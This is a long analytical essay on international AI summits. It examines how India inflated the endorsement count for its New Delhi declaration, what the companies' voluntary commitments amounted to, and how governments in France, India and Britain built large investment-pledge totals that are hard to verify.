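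Some of the bad publicity was not India's fault. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, cancelled his speech a few days ahead, and Bill Gates withdrew hours before his. In the group photograph with Modi, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic refused to hold each other's hands, and their rivalry drew attention away from him. A host who relies on famous guests for publicity takes this risk, as Sunak had found with Musk.

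### How 70 endorsers became 92

Vaishnaw announced the first count before the government had published the declaration. On Friday 20 February he said it had more than 70 signatories, compared with about 60 at the previous summit in Paris, and that he expected more by the end of the next day. He said all the major countries were already included but did not name them, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026). Time noted that few details of the text were available. For about a day, the public knew little about the declaration except that it had more endorsers than the Paris text.

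The text came out late on Saturday with a new total of 88, which Vaishnaw broke down as 86 countries and two international organisations, but Deccan Chronicle put "88 Countries" in the headline of *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On Tuesday the government announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The IT ministry issued a separate release about the additions, Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list later reached 92, including the two organisations.

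A rising count helps a host in several ways. Each increase makes news, so the government could announce the same success on Friday, Saturday and Tuesday. Vaishnaw's starting figure was already higher than the Paris total, so every later one extended the lead. An early count may also persuade undecided governments, since a ministry that sees 70 others on the list has less reason to worry about joining and more to fear from being left out. Starting with a figure it is sure of also means the host won't have to lower it later.

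The signatories added after Saturday cannot have weakened the declaration, because its text was already public. The increase from 70 to 88 is harder to interpret. Vaishnaw said on Friday that many ministers were "still in discussions", which could mean they were negotiating the wording or only waiting for approval from home.

The government's claims about the declaration's support grew faster than the list of countries supporting it. Its magazine, New India Samachar (2026), said in March that "the world adopted" the declaration, and called the summit India's "new identity" in global AI. The declaration had the support of 90 countries, slightly less than half of the UN's members, and 27 of them belong to the European Union. The government had a stronger case when it contrasted this support with the failure to reach consensus in Paris.

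### What the companies promised

On 19 February, before the declaration was ready, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Thirteen companies signed them, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also names Google, Microsoft and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

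The companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to do more to test their models in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. Amlan Mohanty, who advises the Indian government on AI policy, told Jett and Perlo that these promises came from an "expansive view of what safety means", which covers the economic effects of AI as well as its malicious use.

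The first promise required little new work from some signatories. Anthropic had been publishing data on how its models are used since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. The promise may still have been useful if it led other companies to publish similar data or made the figures easier to compare. The second promise suited India because the country has 22 official languages, and an AI system that works poorly in most of them is of limited use to its citizens. It also suited the companies, which wanted Indian customers. Anthropic said during the summit that India had become its second-largest market.

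These promises were much less demanding than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, because nothing in them could stop a product. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports mixed opinions of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that none of the risks delegates had discussed "with greater urgency than ever", from child safety to loss of control over AI, reached the official outcome.

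Vaishnaw claimed that the commitments put India "at the forefront of building a Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. The claim is stronger for India than for the Global South, since six of the ten signatories named above are American and the other four are Indian. But the second promise could also benefit languages spoken in Africa and Latin America, if companies keep it.

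### Which developing countries India led

The best evidence for India's claim to leadership is how it organised the preparations. Each of the seven working groups had an Indian chair and one or two foreign co-chairs, and MP-IDSA expected the groups' discussions to shape the leaders' declaration. The table lists each group's co-chairs and what the declaration took from that group's subject.

| Working group | Co-chairs | Result in the declaration |
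|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Philippines, Rwanda | Principles for retraining workers and a "playbook" on workforce development |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Switzerland, Nigeria | A platform for exchanging knowledge, still in development |
| Safe and trusted AI | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and tests, with a guidance note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | France | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |
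| Science | Canada, Singapore | A network of scientific institutions |
| Democratising AI resources | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |

Seven of the thirteen co-chairs were developing countries: the Philippines, Rwanda, Nigeria, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and Indonesia. Egypt and Kenya shared responsibility for access to computing power, data and models, the subject most important to India's argument. Co-chairing gave these countries a formal role in preparing the summit, though it doesn't show how much of the final wording came from them.

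Their gains in the text were modest. Every result in the table is a document, a network or a website, and the endorsers only took note of most of them. A ministry in Kigali could find a training guide or a collection of software tests useful, but neither would help a Rwandan university that cannot afford the chips to run a model.

The list of endorsers also raises doubts about India's claim to lead. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are on it. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, is the only one of the thirteen working group co-chairs that did not endorse the declaration. South Africa and the African Union Commission are also missing, though all three had endorsed the Paris statement. Slow paperwork may explain these gaps, so they don't prove that anyone objected. Still, India had helped the African Union join the G20 and would surely have wanted the Union's name on the list. India did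 better in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 13 countries endorsed the text, including Brazil, Mexico and Colombia.

Reporters published little about what African and Latin American participants thought. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and the leaders of Bolivia and Mauritius attended. But Jett and Perlo quote no one from an African or Latin American government, and neither does Nolan in her report on the results. Most of the people who spoke to them about the needs of developing countries worked for American or European organisations. One of them, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said he had seen "real hunger" among countries, companies and communities for open-source AI suited to local cultures. The coverage therefore doesn't show whether African and Latin American governments regarded India as their leader.

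China endorsed the declaration but sent no head of state, and a participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent". *Scaling the summit*, an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, says that China sent no delegation at all because of the Lunar New Year holiday. The holiday's date is known years in advance, so India could have avoided the clash, but nobody has shown that it chose the dates on purpose.

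The small Chinese presence helped India in one way, by leaving Modi with less competition for attention. China is India's main rival for the leadership of developing countries on AI. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors by MP-IDSA's count, compared with the 90 countries that endorsed India's text.

China hardly took part in the New Delhi summit, which hurt India's case for sharing AI resources. The United States and China control between 85 and 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, by the estimates reporters used, so any serious offer of access would have to come mostly from them. The senior American delegate, Michael Kratsios, announced new World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems and encouraged them to build on American technology. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral,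 warned delegates about this kind of dependence and said that every organisation using AI needed its own access to the "turn-on and turn-off button".

India had reasons not to press Washington. During the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals. Some delegates had hoped the summit would produce a coalition of middle powers able to challenge the two leading AI powers, but Nolan reports that they left disappointed. Indian officials could reply that confronting Washington would have lost India the American endorsement and done nothing for poorer countries.

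### The commons and the charter since February

The results announced in New Delhi depend on continued work. In April, NeGD (2026) was still promoting the Global AI Impact Commons as a "dynamic repository" of AI projects from around the world. Each entry describes what a project achieved, who ran it and what money, technology and staff it needed. Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use and African countries are now trying out. They think it can spread because it needs few resources and those countries share India's common-law tradition.

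Singh and colleagues know the project well because Carnegie India contributed to the Commons and advised the working group behind it, which makes their doubts more persuasive than their praise. They say the Commons could become an unreliable archive without constant checking and updating, a permanent institution to run it and stable funding. They also suggest adding failed projects, which would help officials in other countries avoid expensive mistakes but would appeal less to a host that wants to advertise successes. They don't report how many governments use the Commons or have copied anything from it, which would be the best test of its value.

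By April, 25 countries and international organisations had endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. This was just over a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration, although both are voluntary. Many governments were evidently willing to take note of a plan for wider access to AI but had not endorsed the plan itself, though some may have needed more time.

India has continued to make its case in larger forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said there that India remained committed to safe, trustworthy and inclusive AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). In November India also signed a declaration on AI supply chains with a smaller and richer group of nine other countries, as Hindustan Times reported in *San Francisco Declaration* (2026).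 That agreement covers critical minerals, chip design and energy, so it deals more directly with the resources for building AI than anything India obtained for the rest of the Global South in New Delhi.

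## Investment pledges announced at the summits

The hosts in Paris and New Delhi announced investment pledges as well as lists of signatories. Macron's total was €109 billion, and Indian ministers gave several totals between $200 billion and $270 billion. Nearly all of this money belongs to companies and foreign funds, which may not spend it. Outsiders struggle to check the totals because each combines very different kinds of promise.

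### How a government arrives at its total

Investors choose the figures that go into a headline total. The Reuters reporter Stargardter got his list of the Paris pledges from the Élysée and the companies, neither of which had any reason to prefer a low number. The government then adds up the figures even though they cover different periods. In Paris, Brookfield's pledge ran to 2030 and Amazon's to 2031. In New Delhi, Adani's ran to 2035. A total "over the coming years" can't sensibly be compared with an annual budget or another country's total.

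Some of the investment announced at the summits had already been pledged elsewhere. The list for Paris included Amazon, which had pledged €1.2 billion nine months earlier at Choose France, Macron's annual summit for foreign investors. Some of the new pledges were not firm commitments. The computing company Fluidstack had signed only a memorandum of understanding with the French government, which is usually not binding. Digital Realty, which leases out data centres, promised a sum that "could reach" €6 billion.

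What the money buys also matters. The computer chips in a data centre cost several times as much as the building, power and cooling. In June 2026 the Japanese group SoftBank pledged up to €75 billion for data centres in France. Its head, Masayoshi Son, said that with chips and computing systems the value could approach $750 billion, more than eight times the pledge, according to Al Bayan's *بـ 108 مليارات دولار.. ماكرون يكشف حصيلة تاريخية لقمة «اختر فرنسا»*. He added that SoftBank would not finance all of it itself.

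Companies rarely say which of these costs their pledges include, but dividing a pledge by the planned electrical capacity gives a clue. The figures below come from Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026), the government's press kit for that month's investment summit.

| Investor | Pledge | Planned capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Group | Up to €4 billion | About 0.5 GW | €8 billion |
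| Verne and Ardian | Up to €5 billion | 0.5 GW | €10 billion |
| SoftBank | Up to €75 billion | 5 GW | €15 billion |
| Nebius | Over €8 billion | 0.24 GW | €33 billion |

Nebius rents out computing power, so its pledge probably includes its chips, while the others seem to have counted mostly buildings and electrical equipment. Both methods are valid, but adding Nebius's pledge to SoftBank's combines different kinds of spending. The difference also affects how much of the money stays in the host country, because local firms do much of the construction, whereas Nvidia designs most of the chips in the United States and has them made in Taiwan. Neither kind of spending creates many permanent jobs. SoftBank expects its first €45 billion to create about 8,600 construction jobs but only 900 jobs running the centres, or one for every €50 million.

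One summit can produce two totals. The French government valued all 71 projects announced at the June 2026 summit at €93 billion, but *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gave a higher figure for AI and data centres alone. The higher figure seems to be the sum of the maximum pledges, since SoftBank's €75 billion, Brookfield's €30 billion and Verne and Ardian's €5 billion already make €110 billion. The official total is lower, so the government must have left some of this out. It probably counted only SoftBank's first stage and the €10 billion that Brookfield had added to an older pledge. If so, the government was more careful here than the press.

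### Why companies and hosts both want a large number

Governments that hold back announcements for a major event may also seek out new projects to announce there. The clearest example is from Britain, although it involved Donald Trump's state visit in September 2025 rather than an AI summit. Sources told The Guardian that British officials had approached OpenAI and the data centre company Nscale before the visit because they wanted a project to announce, according to Arab48's *شكوك تحيط باستثمارات "أوبن إيه آي" المعلنة في مشروع "ستارغيت* (2026). The result was Stargate UK, with a site in north-east England. OpenAI suspended its plans in April 2026, citing regulation and energy prices. Documents that The Guardian obtained under freedom of information law showed that neither company had met the local authorities responsible for the site.

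The British government had also said that the surrounding "AI Growth Zone" could attract up to £30 billion. The technology ministry later explained that £20 billion of this was the amount someone would have to spend to use the site's 1.1 gigawatts of electricity, and no investor had promised that money. In *Zoned by the Applicants*, the blogger europeanpowell (2026) adds that ten large data centres in the area had received planning permission six months before the government created the zone. He is not a neutral source, because he draws on a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, which he advised. However, the ministry's explanation of its own figure is hard to dispute.

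Companies gain publicity from their pledges and may also gain help from the state. A firm that wants to build a data centre needs land, permits and above all electricity, and the state controls or influences all three. Sia Partners' *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (2026) cites Amazon's estimate that connecting a data centre to the grid can take up to seven years in Europe, compared with about two years to build it. France offers selected sites a connection in three or four years. An investor whose project the president has praised in public can reasonably expect officials to respond to its requests.

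In return, firms offer governments praise as well as investment. When Britain announced several data centre investments in 2024, the UK government's *Tech Secretary welcomes foreign investment in UK data centres* quoted the head of the American company CyrusOne, who said that a recent government decision to treat data centres as critical national infrastructure had given his firm the confidence to expand. The minister could then present the investment as evidence that the policy worked.

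Neither side risks much by exaggerating when a pledge is announced. A company that pledges "up to" an amount can spend less without breaking its word, and the minister who announced the pledge may have left the post by the time any shortfall is clear. A host government that wants the data centres built has a reason to be stricter, because developers who reserve grid capacity and never use it make other projects wait for a connection.

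### The €109 billion announced in Paris

In his speech at the Grand Palais, published on the official website Vie publique, Macron said that the summit had "confirmed" €109 billion of private investment, French and foreign. "Private" was a loose description, because the largest pledge came from the United Arab Emirates through MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and one of MGX's partners in France is Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. "Confirmed" was even looser, because the Emirati amount was still uncertain. When the two countries signed their agreement on 6 February 2025, the French presidency gave a range of €30 billion to €50 billion, and Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* (2025) reported, citing Macron's administration, that the Emirati money "might" total €50 billion.

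The table lists the main pledges with known amounts, most of them from Stargardter's list. The period of Brookfield's pledge comes from the Tunisian business magazine Managers (2025), and the amount of Iliad's comes from Capacity's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*.

| Investor | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (MGX) | €30–50 billion | An AI campus of one gigawatt, "in the years ahead" |
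| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | By 2030, with €15 billion for data centres |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, due to operate by 2026 |
| Amazon | €6 billion | Cloud infrastructure by 2031, partly pledged in May 2024 |
| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo | $5 billion (€4.8 billion) | First tranche of funding for energy projects linked to AI |
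| Iliad (France) | €3 billion | AI infrastructure |
| Equinix | €0.63 billion | Part of a €0.75 billion pledge for data centres |

These eight pledges come to about €100 billion if the Emirati one is worth €50 billion, and about €80 billion if it is worth €30 billion. In the first case, smaller investors could easily account for the other €9 billion of the announced €109 billion. In the second, they would have to account for €29 billion, or nearly three more pledges the size of Fluidstack's. The French government therefore almost certainly counted the Emirati pledge at its maximum. Using the maximum instead of the minimum would have raised the total from €89 billion to €109 billion, an increase of about a fifth.

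A pledge's **additionality** is the part that had not already been announced and would not have happened without the summit. Amazon's pledge had none, because it had already been announced. Digital Realty and Equinix already ran data centres in France and might well have expanded there anyway. The Emirati agreement is more likely to be additional, since the two presidents signed it four days before the summit opened and the approaching summit may have helped them to finish it. But France was also offering investors nuclear electricity and prepared sites, which it could have done without holding a summit.

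In Paris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced an even larger sum. She said the EU would "mobilise" €200 billion for AI through an initiative called InvestAI, a term that covers both public money and the private money officials hope will follow it. A group of European companies and investors had promised €150 billion of the total, and von der Leyen added €50 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The Commission planned to take its first contributions from existing EU programmes, so the public part wasn't all new money. In a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, French deputies cited the €109 billion and the €200 billion together as evidence that France and Europe were keeping up with the United States. The two sums can't simply be added, because a European company building in France could be counted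 in both.

### What had happened in France by late 2026

French ministers have followed up the pledges mainly by counting sites. On 13 January 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the junior minister for AI, told deputies that 75 percent of the twelve main projects from the summit had secured their sites, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires économiques* (2026). Seventeen days later her ministry, the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique, made a weaker claim in *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). It reported that over 75 percent of thirteen developers, some of whom had made their pledges at Choose France events, had secured a site or were in the process of doing so. Both figures ignore the size of the projects, so a €600 million pledge counts as much as one of €50 billion.

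The ministry's electricity figures are more useful. Developers were seeking 28.6 gigawatts of power, and 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth, had both a site and a grid operator's commitment to connect it. That is still almost four times France's data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Telepolis' *Francja ma dość. Wyda 110 mld euro na własne SI* puts at about 1.5 gigawatts. The 28.6 gigawatts probably overstates what developers will build because, as Sia Partners notes, some operators reserve more capacity than they need in case they grow.

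Construction has begun on the best-known project, the Emirati campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris. Its planned capacity is 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts by the end of 2029, according to Clubic's *Sommet de Paris sur l'IA* (2026), which summarises the government's review one year after the summit. Alliancy's *La France s’impose dans la bataille européenne des infrastructures d’IA* (2026) puts the cost of the first phase at between €7.5 billion and €8.5 billion. In June MGX and Bpifrance said they would soon choose a second site, worth about €7.5 billion. The first phase and the second site together total at most €16 billion, about half of the lower Emirati figure and a third of the higher one.

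Brookfield has raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and split it between two sites in northern France, but Telepolis reports that the company does not expect to have power until 2029. OpCore, a data centre business co-owned by Iliad, plans to spend an estimated €4 billion converting an old power station at Montereau.

The best evidence of completed work comes from Digital Realty. At Choose France in 2026, the company announced no new money but reported progress on a €5.2 billion programme from the previous year, which is an unusual use of a summit by an investor. It said it had finished its Paris Digital Park at La Courneuve, started work at Dugny and committed to all the other planned projects. This is the company's own account, and the programme is somewhat smaller than the €6 billion it had mentioned in Paris.

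None of these figures shows how much money investors have spent. France has kept announcing investments, adding the €93 billion in June and nearly €15 billion more at a summit for French companies in November, according to Euronews' *Près de 15 milliards d'euros d'investissements nouveaux annoncés* (2026). Stanciuc's *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (2026) described Macron's promotion of French AI at the G7 summit in June as a pitch built on "other people's billions".

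The French government afterwards set up a task force that now helps 52 companies, and it brought the developers and the grid operator together a year after the summit. A president who has announced €109 billion in investment has a strong reason to remove obstacles to it, which gives some support to the claim about political will. The arrangement may not last, though. Telepolis reports that investors rely heavily on support from Macron's office, and his term ends in 2027.

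### Two totals in New Delhi

During the New Delhi summit, Vaishnaw said he expected up to $200 billion of investment over the next two years, in everything from data centres to applications, according to Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Then, on 20 February, he said that commitments for infrastructure alone had passed $250 billion. Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026) reports that this covered data centres, computing, digital connectivity and power. He also mentioned about $20 billion of venture capital, and Asianet Newsable's *India gets $250B infra, $20B VC pledges at AI Summit* (2026) gives the total as $270 billion.

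The government later made a more modest claim. IANS's *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026) quotes an official statement of 2 March that "over $200 billion" of investment was "expected", and mentions no two-year limit. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* had already used "more than $200 billion" on 20 February, while also quoting the minister's higher figure.

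The difference between $200 billion and $250 billion matters less than the difference between two years and ten. Two Indian conglomerates made most of the pledges. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. If Reliance spends its money evenly, two years' worth is two-sevenths of it. For Adani, two years' worth is two-ninths if it finishes at the start of 2035:

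(2/7 × $110 billion) + (2/9 × $100 billion) = $31.4 billion + $22.2 billion ≈ $54 billion

If Adani takes until the end of 2035, the sum falls to about $51 billion. So the $210 billion in pledges would bring in about a quarter of the minister's $200 billion within two years. The rest of the $250 billion, plus the venture capital, comes to $60 billion. Even if all of that arrived within two years, the total would be about $114 billion. Vaishnaw may have been forecasting all investment in Indian AI, including projects nobody announced at the summit, but then not all of it would be due to the summit. These estimates also assume that companies spread their spending evenly, which is generous because builders of large data centres often spend the first years acquiring land and waiting for power.

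Some of the $250 billion may also have been announced before the summit. Google had announced $15 billion for a data centre hub in the city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft had announced $17.5 billion for India that December. If the total includes both, $32.5 billion of it was at least two months old. Google is building its hub with a joint venture of the Adani Group, so the same project could appear in both Google's and Adani's figures. Outlook Business' *Ambani, Adani Pledge $210 Bn For India's AI Push* lists a $50 billion commitment by Microsoft among the summit's announcements, but Microsoft meant that sum for the whole Global South.

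Adani also expected its $100 billion to prompt other companies to invest another $150 billion in servers, cloud platforms and supporting industries, creating a $250 billion "ecosystem". The minister's total for the whole summit was also $250 billion, but Adani's figure includes its own projection of what other companies might invest.

Vaishnaw said that the numbers were important but that the world's confidence in India's role in AI mattered more. This fits his government's wider claim to speak for developing countries, but the pledges are weak evidence of the world's confidence. Reliance and Adani account for 84 percent of the $250 billion, and both are Indian companies whose main businesses are in India. Their pledges reflect Indian business's confidence in India, a wish to please the government, or both.

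Little evidence of spending has appeared since February. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said that 120 megawatts of capacity would come online later in 2026 (Kariappa 2026, *AI Impact Summit*), which gives outsiders one early date to check. At the French prices in the table above, a data centre of that size would cost roughly $2 billion without chips and perhaps $5 billion with them. Meeting the date would show that Reliance is building, but the company would still have more than 95 percent of its pledge to spend.

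### CoreWeave's £1 billion and the British ministry

Britain's best-known disputed pledge was announced shortly before a summit but was not part of it. On 10 May 2024, eleven days before the Seoul summit that Britain co-hosted, CoreWeave (2024), an American company that rents out computing power for AI, announced a £1 billion investment in Britain and said it planned to open two data centres there that year. In the company's release, which CoreWeave also published for its investors, Michelle Donelan said the money would "bring two new data centres to our shores" and called it "a resounding vote of confidence in our approach to AI". A UK government release included the pledge in a £2 billion total for investment announced that week.

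CoreWeave did open two sites. Capacity's *CoreWeave’s £1bn UK investment expands with new data centre* reports that the first began operating in Crawley in October 2024 with Digital Realty, and the second in London's Docklands that December with Global Switch. Both partners' main business is leasing space in data centres. In March 2026 The Guardian reported that CoreWeave had rented space in existing buildings, so the only new part of Donelan's "new data centres" was CoreWeave's equipment.

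CoreWeave had been open about its partners. When it announced the openings in January 2025, on the day the government published its AI plan, its chief business officer, Mike Mattacola, said he was pleased to work with both, according to UKTN's *CoreWeave opens two UK data centres as AI action plan launches* (2025). A company that rents its buildings can also still invest heavily. The Crawley site runs on Nvidia's H200 chips, and a company can spend hundreds of millions of pounds on chips without building anything. Renting might also have given British researchers and firms computing power sooner than waiting for new buildings. But Donelan had promised the public something different, and much of the money for such chips goes abroad.

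More broadly, the newspaper alleged that "phantom investments" filled the British data centre industry. It found that a site in Essex where Nscale had promised a large AI data centre by 2026 was still a scaffolding yard. The technology ministry rejected the allegation, saying that AI had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since the government took office. However, Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) reports that the ministry admitted there was no contract for a £1.9 billion investment, although a press release had said that the company had signed one. The ministry also said that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

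The second admission is more serious. A ministry can be misled about one contract, but a government that checks none of the pledges has no basis for presenting their total as an achievement. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, offered a better defence in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid 'phantom funding' scrutiny*, saying that the sums covered a pipeline of projects at different stages and that nobody was claiming to be operating "sixty-eight billion or whatever" of data centres already. He pointed to working data centres in Lancashire and construction in the north-east. Large building projects do proceed in stages, but ministers seldom mention the pipeline when they announce the total.

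Both of Britain's main parties have made such announcements, the Conservatives through Donelan and Labour later in government. The practice therefore doesn't depend on one politician's wish for credit or on there being a summit.

### How to judge a pledge

There seems to be no systematic study of how much of the money announced at AI summits is later spent. National statistics offer a rough check. *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's Office for National Statistics put 2025 investment in digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion. That was about three times the figure under the old method, but under the new method investment had fallen by 4 percent in a year. The ministry's £100 billion covers a longer period and may include money that investors put into AI companies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a construction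 boom should eventually show up in the statistics, and the 2025 figures don't show one.

Totals of announced investment don't show how much companies have invested. In a report on French data centres, the École de guerre économique (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of $69 billion of investment announced in nine months. The official Choose France press kit has a table of "amounts invested" since 2018, but its €87 billion total is the sum of what companies announced each year. Those companies include MGX, Brookfield and Digital Realty, which were also in the Paris total.

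In an older case, the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn promised at the White House in 2017 to invest $10 billion in Wisconsin and create 13,000 jobs. Four years later, it agreed with the state on a new plan for $672 million and 1,454 jobs. A president's presence at the announcement therefore does not guarantee the promised investment, though one case cannot establish how much pledges shrink on average.

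Anyone reading about the next headline total can learn a good deal from a few checks:

- Find the investor's own statement. If only the government gives a figure, ask if it is a promise or an estimate of what a site would need, like the £20 billion in north-east England.
- Divide the sum by the number of years. If nobody has stated a period, the figure can't support any claim about the near future.
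- Search for the same investor and the same town in earlier announcements, including those of partners who may be counting the same building.
- Replace "up to" with the first phase. For SoftBank in France that means €45 billion and not €75 billion.
- Ask who will pay. SoftBank's plan depends on lenders and on large cloud companies that have decisions of their own to make.
- Divide the sum by the planned capacity. In France in 2026, about €10 billion to €15 billion per gigawatt suggested a building without chips, and more than €30 billion suggested that the chips were included.
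- Look for a site with planning permission and a date for its grid connection. Without a connection, a finished building is of no use.
- Ask what the host did that the investor needed. A faster grid connection is some evidence that the government made a difference. Planning permission granted long before the announcement is evidence that it didn't.
- Note the first date on which something should be working, and check again then. For Fouju it is the end of 2027, several months after Macron leaves office.

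## What governments gained at home by signing or refusing to sign

A host can take credit for the whole summit, while a government that only attends has its speech, its place in the photograph and its decision on whether to sign the declaration.

### Why a refusal tells people more than a signature

An endorsement reveals a government's views only if governments with other views would have acted differently. When a text asks for very little, supporters and opponents of international rules can both endorse it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all governments want strong international rules on AI. Of these, 95 percent endorse a declaration, but so do 85 percent of the others. Before the summit, an observer would put the chance that a given country wants strong rules at 50 percent. If the country signs, that chance hardly changes:

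0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 percent

If it refuses, the chance halves:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 25 percent

Refusing to sign is risky because observers will assume that a country refused for the usual reason. A government with an unusual reason, such as thinking the text too weak, has to explain itself, and people may not believe the explanation.

A government that signs does the host a favour, which the host may return, and spares its ministers questions about why the country is missing from the list of signatories. If it refuses, it loses some of the host's goodwill, which a superpower can do without more easily than a small country can.

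### Washington's announcements during the Bletchley week

The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but also competed with Britain, the summit's host, for attention. On 26 October 2023, the day of Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, Vice-President Kamala Harris's office announced her visit to Britain. *Statement by Press Secretary to the Vice President Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) presented the trip as advancing the Biden administration's global leadership on AI. Four days later Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government, while Sunak had no comparable legal requirement to announce.

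On 1 November, while delegates met at Bletchley Park, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. Theresa May was in the audience, according to the transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention.

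The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists what Vice President Kamala Harris announced. The main item was an American AI safety institute, which The National (2023) described as imitating the one Sunak had called a world first a week earlier. Ten foundations had also promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. An American declaration on military AI had been joined by 31 countries, including Britain, slightly more than had endorsed the Bletchley declaration.

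Harris also wanted governments to address the "full spectrum" of AI risks, including bias and discrimination, whereas Sunak had concentrated on the most advanced models. Her emphasis suited the civil rights, labour and consumer groups she had brought together that July, whose support Democrats need. A second press release, the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, was plainly for American readers. It collected headlines from four American news organisations and noted that this was her fourteenth foreign trip.

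Some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak, according to The Star's *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI risks* (2023). Harris had invited research groups to a private event at the embassy, so some of them might have had to leave Bletchley Park early. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit".

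Politico's reporters wrote that "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss". The Tech Oversight Project (2024), an American group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, reprinted their article on 22 July 2024. Biden had left the presidential race and endorsed Harris the day before, so her London speech was now part of a presidential candidate's record.

Both governments denied any rivalry. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plan for an institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. A Downing Street source was "V pleased" to have "such a strong cast list" (LBC, *Vice president Harris sets out measures*). Sunak told Harris that her speech was "incredibly significant" (Harris, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*, 2023). The next day Harris credited him with "great leadership" (Harris,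 *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, 2023).

Officials would have denied a quarrel whether or not there was one. Their claim of advance notice is plausible, because the American plan already provided for cooperation with the British institute, but it doesn't explain why Harris spoke in London on the summit's first day. Washington made it harder for Sunak to claim that Britain led the world on AI safety, but he could still claim to have brought the governments together. American participation was much of the evidence for that.

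### What China gained from a seat

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States updated its export policy. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the Chinese delegation promoted the initiative at Bletchley Park. China, like the United States, used Britain's summit to advertise its own programme.

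The Chinese press presented China as an equal of the other powers. The Global Times article *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) put China first in its headline and carried a photograph of Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister, speaking while the American commerce secretary and Michelle Donelan listened. China Daily (2023) argued that anyone with a basic knowledge of AI would see that a global summit on it needed China.

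The second day was less flattering to China, which Britain left off its list of participants in the senior meeting. No Chinese official appeared in the group photograph. But China said it had attended, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the blogger plawiuk (2023) in *China took part in leaders AI meeting*.

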